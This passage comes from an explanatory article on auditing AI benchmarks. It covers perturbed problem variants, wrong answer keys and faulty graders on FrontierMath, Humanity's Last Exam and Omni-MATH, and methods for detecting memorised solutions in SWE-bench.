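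To see whether the size of the numbers mattered, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its answers. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, so it explains only part of this model's 7.9-point drop. Długosz and colleagues reach a similar view of Gemma2-9b, one of two models for which they find no better explanation than memorised patterns.

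Other models failed for other reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write code to do the arithmetic, and Gemma-2b's disappeared when it was prompted to list the quantities before solving the problem. All 20 models were small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

GPT-4o was already unaffected by new names and numbers in 2024, so this test is of little use for stronger models. The variants are also public now, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on them and cautions that they came out before the model's training cutoff. *GSM-SEM* (2026) avoids this problem by generating new variants for each evaluation. It keeps the final answers the same so that the answer key doesn't need updating, but a model that recognises the original problem and remembers its answer will still be right.

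More drastic changes still lower the scores of some leading models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, including distorted syntax and visual encodings of the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Some open models scored zero on certain transformations. But a model has to decode the altered text before it can start on the mathematics, so a drop may reflect trouble with decoding.

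### Adding irrelevant material

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program worked as follows:

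1. It changed key words in the question, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. It chose a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

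This produced up to five sentences per question, and the main test used whichever one lowered the model's score most. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute much of the human drop to the test's design, because choosing the worst of up to five results also picks up ordinary human mistakes.

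A second test made the comparison fairer by adding one sentence at random. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the 16 models lost an average of 29. Since people did nearly as well on the altered task as on the original, the models' drop is good evidence that they were matching words.

Progress on the ordinary questions did not remove the weakness. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a BERT model with extra training against small perturbations got the best scores on Jia and Liang's questions. But the model scored higher mainly because it was better at SQuAD in general, and it was not much more robust.

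The irrelevant statements in GSM-Symbolic had a similar effect. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Ivanova and colleagues found this part of the results statistically sound, and every model did significantly worse when the irrelevant statements were added.

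It has not held up as well with newer models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems, and distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests whether the added statements were really irrelevant. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic team worked, never released the NoOp problems, so the retest used 945 new distractors written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all of these, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which ones a reasonable solver could safely ignore, and kept only 117. It rejected one, for example, that added last month's price without making clear which price applied. On the remaining 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, no more than chance could explain.

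The retest used 117 questions, so it could easily miss a real drop of a few points. It also used a language model to judge which statements were irrelevant, which may have kept the ones that are easy for models to ignore. With a second model as the judge, 36% of the distractors were kept instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But the two models agreed only slightly better than chance on which distractors to keep. Testing people on the same problems would better show which statements are misleading, but neither the 2024 study nor the retest reports human scores.

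### Checking the rule behind a right answer

An auditor can also ask the model to state the rule it used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, did this with ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Models and people gave an output grid for each of 480 test inputs and described the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong.

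In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the number that represented each colour, and remove the first two. These numbers are arbitrary labels. The rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid on the test input.

OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the test inputs when given them as text, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. (GPT-4 had solved 25% in 2023, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*.) But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. For another 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Counting only correct grids with the intended rule, o3 scored 55% and people scored between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified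 rules were the intended ones. People may therefore be well ahead of o3 on this measure or about equal to it.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

A model's stated rule may not describe how it found its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they checked. People also saw pictures while the models received digits, so people could not use the numerical shortcuts.

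To test for those shortcuts, the researchers replaced the ten digits in the public ARC-AGI tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2%, and it dropped by about the same amount in a second run. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from 22.5% to 16.8% in the first run and from 23.5% to 13.5% in the second. This suggests that the model has overfitted to the usual digits. But the scores might have fallen only because symbols are harder for a language model to process, and the researchers did not control for that. One could do so by testing the same model with digits and symbols on a kind of grid puzzle it has not trained on.

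*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extends the approach by testing five aspects of a model's grasp of each rule, not just whether it can produce the output grid. It includes 50 new handmade tasks so that it does not depend entirely on public puzzles.

### Designing a variant study

The most useful control is to have people attempt both the originals and the variants, as Jia and Liang did. If people's scores also fall, part of the model's drop probably comes from the variants being harder. A second check, also used with newly written tasks, is to test a model that has not seen the originals.

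When writing variants of a problem, the auditor should draw new numbers from a range that includes the original values, and change names and numbers separately to tell which one mattered. To detect memorised answers, the auditor has to change the right answer, for example by making the problem unsolvable. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes versions of olympiad problems with a necessary premise missing, which reveal when a model is recalling the original answer.

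Someone also has to check every variant's answer. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles like those in ConceptARC. They found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the generated puzzles and corrected them before testing any models.

Finally, the auditor needs a control variant, which changes the wording as much as the matched variant does but keeps the suspected cue. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model uses negations as a sign of a false hypothesis in a 400-item inference benchmark. The auditor rewrites every item twice. In the matched variant, which is as hard as the original, negations appear equally often under every label. In the control variant, they still appear mostly in false hypotheses. The table shows invented results.

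| Original | Control variant | Matched variant | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 89% | The model makes little use of the cue |
| 90% | 88% | 72% | The cue is worth about 16 points |
| 90% | 74% | 73% | Rewriting costs about 16 points and the cue hardly matters |
| 90% | 80% | 66% | Rewriting costs about 10 points and the cue is worth about 14 |

If a model scores lower on rewritten items, it may have memorised the original wording, or the new items may be harder. If people score 95% on all three versions, memorisation becomes more likely. If people fall from 95% to 80% on the rewritten items, difficulty could explain most of the model's drop.

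Because each item appears in every version, the auditor should compare results item by item. Suppose the model that scores 88% and 72% solves 80 items only in the control version and 16 only in the matched one. The difference is 64 out of 400, or 16 points. Its standard error is √(80 + 16 − 64²/400)/400, or 2.3 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. As with repeated runs, adding variants of the same items does not make up for having too few items.

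### What a drop does not show

A lower score on the changed tasks shows that the model's success depended partly on something the auditor changed, but the model may still have the ability being tested. GPT-5.2, for example, solved more than 60% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with unfamiliar symbols, which it could hardly have done by memorising digits.

A model can also be robust to one change and not to another. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored clearly irrelevant statements in school arithmetic, but lost about half its accuracy when the text of contest problems was distorted. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the model's robustness.

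Mondorf and colleagues give the clearest example of real but unreliable ability. They tested open models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs that follow the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the inputs overall. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. That last figure would have been about 1% if its successes had been spread at random, and 63.5% if it had solved either all or none of the inputs in each puzzle. The model seems to have learned many of the rules well enough to apply them often but not every time.

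The model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. Puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tend to produce similar activity even when they look different, but Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this structure to solve the puzzles. They found that models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Part of that gap may come from exposure to the public tasks, but some of the new puzzles may be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the solver usually has to draw the count over the original grid instead of giving it as a separate bar.

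## Rechecking the answer key

Comparing scores on seen and unseen tasks, or on original tasks and their variants, assumes that the benchmark's answer key is correct. When the key is wrong, the benchmark marks a correct solution as wrong and gives credit to a model that repeats the wrong answer.

### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's tasks have wrong keys. On the remaining 1 − e, a model scores whenever it finds the true answer, which it does at a rate r, its true solve rate. On the tasks with wrong keys it scores only when its answer matches the error, at a rate m. Its overall score S is therefore

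S = (1 − e)r + em

and rearranging gives r = (S − em)/(1 − e).

If a model scores 85% on a benchmark where 10% of the answer keys are wrong, its true solve rate, measured on the correctly keyed questions, depends on how often it matches the wrong keys. That rate is about 94% (0.85/0.90) if it matches none of them, 89% if it matches half, and 83% if it matches all. The score understates the true solve rate when the model matches wrong keys at a rate below its overall score, and overstates it when that rate is above the score. The share of wrong keys is therefore not enough to correct the score.

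The rate r applies only to the tasks with correct answer keys. Task writers probably make more mistakes on hard problems. If so, the model would score below r on the other tasks once their keys were corrected.

A perfect solver has r = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, or 90% in the example. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys. To reach a higher score S, it must match at least a share 1 − (1 − S)/e of them, so a score of 95% in the example would mean matching at least half. The same reasoning applies to coding benchmarks, where faulty tests take the place of wrong keys.

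Wrong keys also shrink the gaps between models. If no model matches any wrong keys, two models that truly solve 90% and 80% of tasks score 81% and 72% when a tenth of the keys are wrong, and 52% and 46% when 42% are wrong. The models' order can change if one matches more wrong keys than the other. With a tenth of the keys wrong, a model that truly solves 90% of tasks and matches no wrong keys scores 81%, while one that truly solves 88% and matches 30% of the wrong keys scores 82.2%.

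### What a match with a wrong key suggests

When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, that is evidence that it memorised the key, because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong and a model working it out would be unlikely to reach the same answer. The evidence is stronger when the answers are harder to guess. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses large numbers and complicated expressions as answers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) puts the chance of guessing one correctly at under 1%. If the chance of matching a wrong key is also 1%, a model would match three or more of 20 wrong keys about once in a thousand tries. A model guessing at random on four-option multiple-choice questions would do so nine times in ten.

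A model may match an error in the answer key without having seen the key. The model and the key's author may have made the same natural mistake or relied on the same faulty published result. A match is most suspicious when the error is arbitrary, such as a mistyped digit.

A correct answer that differs from the answer key is evidence that a model is solving the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one of FrontierMath's public problems had an error in its statement, and that several models gave the right answer to the problem as printed, 281718171540. A model repeating a memorised key would have given the answer to the problem the author intended.

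### The FrontierMath audit

More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 problems are research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days, so checking an answer from scratch is slow.

Epoch first estimated the error rate by giving a random subsample of problems a second review, which found errors in about 1 in 20. By October 2025, it estimated that 7% of problems had contained errors at release. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

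More faults turned up in January 2026, when Epoch was testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. In one problem the grader was wrong, so Epoch re-marked the stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. In another the problem statement was wrong, so the stored answers couldn't be re-marked, and Epoch reran the problem for every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two configurations solved the corrected version.

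On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to review them before it published new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June, and the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these totals:

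| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

In its notices, Epoch does not name the models that did the review, describe their instructions, or say how many flags the human reviewers rejected. The final total is about 30 problems higher than a third of 350. Either the human reviewers found faults that the first pass had missed, or the 42% includes some errors that Epoch had not classed as fatal.

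Epoch had drawn the problems at random, so bad sampling does not explain the low early estimate. If both counts use the same definition of an error and the problems were similar, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. A reviewer who reads a plausible solution without redoing the work can easily miss a small mistake. To interpret an error rate from a human review, the auditor also needs to estimate how many errors the reviewers miss, for example by planting some known ones.

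Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on version 2 and the rankings were similar. The formula predicts both results if models rarely matched the incorrect answer keys. Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The corrections may not explain the whole rise, however. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, reports that GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% on Tier 4 in version 1 to 72.5% in version 2, and attributes the rise mostly to the corrections. The first score is 17 of the 48 private problems in version 1. Version 2 has 41 private problems, and 72.5% fits 29 out of 40, with one unscored. If GPT-5.5 solved the same 17 problems as before, it also solved 12 others. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so the corrections could explain the whole rise only if the model solved every corrected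 problem. That is possible, but chance differences between runs or a change of settings probably contributed.

Corrections can also make a problem easier. Adding a missing condition may give the solver a hint, and part of the higher score then comes from that hint rather than from credit the model had already earned.

It was reasonable to worry that OpenAI's models had memorised FrontierMath's answer key, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. The gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. If OpenAI's models had memorised many wrong answers, they should have lost points when Epoch corrected the key, and fallen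 behind competitors that never had access to the solutions. The rankings hardly moved, which is some further evidence against memorisation, though it is weaker if most of the corrections changed the problem statements and not the answers. A more direct test would be to count how many of the models' old answers to the 135 corrected problems match the old key.

High scores on version 2 are also evidence that most of the new keys are correct. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Unless the model gave wrong answers that matched wrong keys, at most one of those 41 keys can still be wrong.

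### Epoch's 2025 estimate of what was within reach

In October 2025 the best score on a single run of Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tried to work out how much further the models of the time could get with unlimited attempts. It went as follows:

1. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. The share it had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch judged that this share would level off below 50%.
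2. It pooled these with 95 other runs by various models. Between them, the models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%.
3. It allowed 7 points for what more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add, and about as much again for the other models. This gave a limit of 70%.
4. It assumed that 10% of the problems had errors, which left 20% that were probably sound but beyond the models' reach.

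Claude Fable 5's 87% does not refute the 70% limit, which applied to models eight months older. But later corrections undermine the last step. Epoch corrected or removed 128 problems in Tiers 1–3. At most ten of those were public, so version 1 had between 162 and 172 private problems without known errors, and models had already received credit for 165.

If models never got credit on a faulty problem, the models of 2025 had between them solved nearly every sound one, and the limit Epoch was measuring came mostly from the answer key. If models did get credit on some faulty problems, perhaps by guessing what the author had meant, then an unknown number of sound problems were out of reach. In that case 42% is too high a value for e in the formula, because e should count only the problems where a true answer is marked wrong. Epoch could find out which case holds by checking how many of the 165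 problems it later changed.

Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch concluded that more attempts would not lead to many more solved problems. But up to 125 problems were unsolved at that point, and many of them may have had wrong answer keys, which no correct answer could match.

Epoch also suggested that a new model is more reliable if its gains come mostly from problems that earlier models had sometimes solved, and more capable if it solves many that no model had solved before. This comparison works only if all the models are marked against the same answer key. Some problems that look newly solved in version 2 may be ones that earlier models answered correctly but were marked wrong on.

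### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. Earlier reviews, including White's 2025 review of its chemistry and biology questions, had reported ambiguous questions, wrong answers, and explanations that did not match the answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then audited the whole set in *HLE-Verified*.

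The team split each item into the question, the final answer and the explanation, and outside experts judged each part. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed only 668 items unchanged. An item passed only if they found nothing wrong with the question or the answer.

Two separate teams of experts each proposed a correction for every item that looked repairable, keeping the point of the question. In-house experts then chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain in an "uncertain" set, each with a note on what is in doubt and what kind of specialist could settle it.

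These counts don't mean that 73% of the original keys were wrong, because ten of the audit's 19 defect categories concern the explanation, which graders normally ignore, and an uncertain item may well be correct. The change in scores gives a better idea of how many items were causing models to be marked wrongly. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other items did not change, these faulty items made up about a quarter of the total (8.5/35, using the midpoint of each range).

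If those faulty items never accepted a correct response, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 75% on the original exam. The best score OpenAI lists is 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, which would be equivalent to solving 87% of the sound questions. This is only a rough illustration. The questions are public, so models may have memorised some of the wrong answers, and some faulty items probably do accept a correct response.

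Because model answers were part of the evidence, items where those answers differed from the key may also have received closer scrutiny. If the experts then favoured the models' answers when repairing items, scores would rise even where a repair was wrong. Zhai and colleagues treated model output as secondary evidence and left the decisions to experts, which limits this problem but can't rule it out.

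### When the judge is also at fault

Even when the answer key is correct, a grader can mark a correct response wrong because it doesn't recognize that the two are equivalent. This matters most in mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways.

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 85% on it. Its usual grader is Omni-Judge, a language model that compares each response with the reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked both the problems and Omni-Judge in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

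A mathematician went through all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of grading, mostly because they required a proof or an estimate or depended on an image. One tagged problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that was missing. GPT-5 pointed this out and requested the figure, and Omni-Judge marked the response wrong. On another, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's rules, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it wasn't the exact answer.

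The team then had five models answer the remaining 4,181 problems and graded every response with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro came first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge scored it 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest.

The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined a random 100 of these. In 14, the problem or its reference answer was flawed. When those were excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it did not recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case the reference answer was a sum, which GPT-5 had simplified to n(n+1)/3, rounded up. The mathematicians needed help from several language models to confirm that the two were equal.

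The formula can take account of this. If the judge rejects a share f of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones on tasks with sound keys, then

S = (1 − e)[r(1 − f) + (1 − r)a] + em

and the honest ceiling falls to (1 − e)(1 − f). When f is the same for every model, it lowers all the scores and leaves the order alone. On Omni-MATH it evidently was not the same. Suppose that one model solves 95% of problems but writes its answers in a form that makes the judge reject 12% of the right ones. Another solves 90%, and the judge rejects only 3%. With perfect keys and no wrong answers accepted, the better model scores 83.6% and the weaker one 87.3%.

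Even a better judge can mark a correct answer wrong when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a more general answer, which was correct. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, followed its instruction to trust the reference and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge, usually the worse judge, marked it right.

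### Why auditors should also check the tasks that models pass

Auditors start with the problems a strong model got wrong, because the answer key may be at fault and the model's answer often shows where to look. They don't examine the problems it passed, so they can find errors that lowered the score but miss those that raised it.

If a share e of the benchmark's answer keys is wrong and the model matches a share m of those, the wrong keys it matches make up em of the benchmark and count as passes. The wrong keys it doesn't match make up e(1 − m) and count as failures. An auditor who checks only failures will always find m to be zero, whatever its real value, and every correction will raise the score.

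Suppose a model passes 340 of 400 tasks, or 85%. An auditor examines all 60 failures and finds 24 where the model was right and the key was wrong. Restoring those points raises the score to 91%. The auditor then checks 68 of the 340 passes at random and finds two where the model had matched a wrong key. If the rest are similar, there are about ten such passes in all, and the corrected score is about 354 out of 400, or 88.5%.

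Finding two errors in 68 passes gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The full set of 340 passes could contain anywhere from 2 to about 32 errors, which puts the corrected score between 83% and 90.5%. Even if n randomly chosen passes contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate among passes is below roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 passes with no errors to show that the rate is under 1%.

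Several of the audits described so far are open to this bias. The two faults that Epoch fixed in January 2026 were found while it was testing a model, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that both fixes gave models more credit. In the word-sense study discussed earlier, the lexicographers reviewed disputed labels, so they may have missed errors that the models and the old key shared. Ballon and colleagues found their 14 faulty problems among cases where two judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Those cases are not a random sample of Omni-MATH, so 14% is not an estimate of its error rate.

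Reading every problem also finds flawed problems that a model was marked correct on. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement in a particular contest, which nobody could work out without the contest papers. GPT-5 still gave the expected answer, perhaps from recall or a lucky guess at a small number, so an audit of only its failures would have missed the flaw.

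### Using models as auditors

A model can attempt every problem in a benchmark several times and compare its answers with the key, which would take specialists months on something like FrontierMath. It can find typos, missing conditions, incomplete answers and steps in a solution that don't follow. Repeated attempts help to distinguish an error in the key from a hard problem. If a strong model reaches the same answer eight times and the key gives another, the key is worth rechecking, whereas eight different answers may just mean that the problem is too hard for the model.

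The model has to be instructed to look for faults. When Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded responses to the problems that Ballon and colleagues had tagged as unsuitable, neither identified any fault in the problems. They were instructed to compare responses with the reference answer, and they marked reasonable estimates and justified refusals as incorrect.

An auditing model's flags are more likely to be right when more of the benchmark's problems are faulty. If a model flags 90% of faulty problems and 10% of sound ones, about a third of its flags would be right on a benchmark where 5% of problems are faulty, compared with 87% on one where 42% are. Epoch's belief that most of its flags were valid is therefore consistent with its final count, but the same model could raise mostly false alarms on a cleaner benchmark.

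Using several models reduces some mistakes, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 165 FrontierMath problems that models had solved by October 2025, 140 were solved by at least two of Epoch AI's six groups of runs. Epoch AI took this to mean that models from different developers have fairly similar skills. They may well share misconceptions too, so five models rejecting an answer in the key are not five independent pieces of evidence against it.

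If the auditor replaced the key with whatever answer most models gave, the benchmark would start to measure agreement with those models, which is one reason for people to review the flagged items. Where most models were wrong, a later model that found the true answer would lose the point, and models related to the ones used in the audit would have an advantage.

Reviewing a flag is also much easier than finding the error. In the problem about pairs of integers, a reviewer told that the reference answer omits (9, 2) can quickly check this, since 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 9² + 2² is 85, which is 5 × 17. Auditing models should therefore have to give a specific reason for each flag, such as a counterexample or the exact step that fails.

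Reviewers also need to check some problems that the models did not flag. An auditing model that makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key will not flag the error, and similar models are most likely to match these wrong answers when they take the test. To estimate how many such errors remain, people who have not seen the key can solve a random sample of the unflagged problems from scratch.

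## Auditing tests and looking for memorised solutions in coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks grade answers with software tests instead of an answer key. These tests can reject good code or accept incomplete code, and a model can pass even a well-designed test by recalling a published solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues for checking test quality and training exposure separately, since a new task can still have weak tests, and a model may have seen the solution to a well-tested task in training.

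### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and became the standard test of AI coding ability. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems with it. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer has since resolved by changing the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the grading works:

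1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. The grader runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. Passing these should mean that the model has solved the problem.
4. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to make sure that the model has not broken anything else.

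The model gets credit only if it passes every test. The developer's original change, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

Developers wrote these tests to check their own changes, and some tests require details that aren't in the issue. In one task, the issue reports that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the fix. A model that is given only the issue would almost never produce those words.

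In 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove such tasks. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. The reviewers rated how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if even one reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of those reviewed. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 left to form SWE-bench Verified.

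GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. If the Verified tasks are typical of those that survived the review, GPT-4o must also have solved about 8% of the rejected tasks (0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%). Some tasks that reviewers consider unfair can therefore still be solved.

The reviewers had no rating scale for the opposite fault, tests that accept incomplete solutions. They could only mention it in a free-form comment.

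### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

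The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that were not in the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One benchmark task based on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The task is to make Pylint's diagram-drawing program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function with that name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function with that name fails with an import error before the tests run.

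The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original change fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

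OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it had little chance of finding tests that were too easy to pass. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, which suggests that few of their tests are impossibly strict, though some may still accept incomplete code.

### Asking models to recall the fix

OpenAI had begun to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the information that Django had introduced the parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the information still gave it an unintended advantage.

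OpenAI searched more widely for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details it had not revealed. A judge model rated the signs of contamination after each turn. When the signs were strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

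OpenAI published one example of strong contamination for each model, but they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only a task's identification number. It reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the rule for valid usernames. Nothing in the prompt could have helped it work these out.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. The fix it recalled also covered a missing password, as the gold patch does. The hint did not mention passwords, though a programmer might have thought of them.
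- Claude recited several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, including a comment. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy before the fix. Claude had evidently memorised some of Astropy's code, but it might not have seen the fix.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It did not say how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, so we cannot tell from the probe how much of any model's score depends on memory. A model that has memorised a fix might also have been able to write it unaided.

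### Other ways to detect contamination

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts questioned the models. They revealed each task's description piece by piece and noted any details the model added. Every model showed some memory of more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests for more than 18%. The first figure includes cases where the model named only the right file or function, which a good guess could explain.

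Chen and colleagues then disguised the tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did. Three models scored between 6.0 and 11.2 points lower on the disguised tasks. A fourth scored 14.4 points lower, but the researchers had tested it only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of contamination. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the issues had very little effect.

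As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without, which they take as evidence that the disguise does not make tasks harder. But on Verified the same model had lost about a quarter of its solved tasks, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Renaming also stops a model from using its general familiarity with a project like Django, which is useful in real programming work.

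In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether a model could have trained on a fix, without asking it about the task. They first gave the model the beginnings of unusual snippets that recur in a project. If it completed enough of them exactly, the project was probably in its training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. The method worked well on open models whose training data is known.

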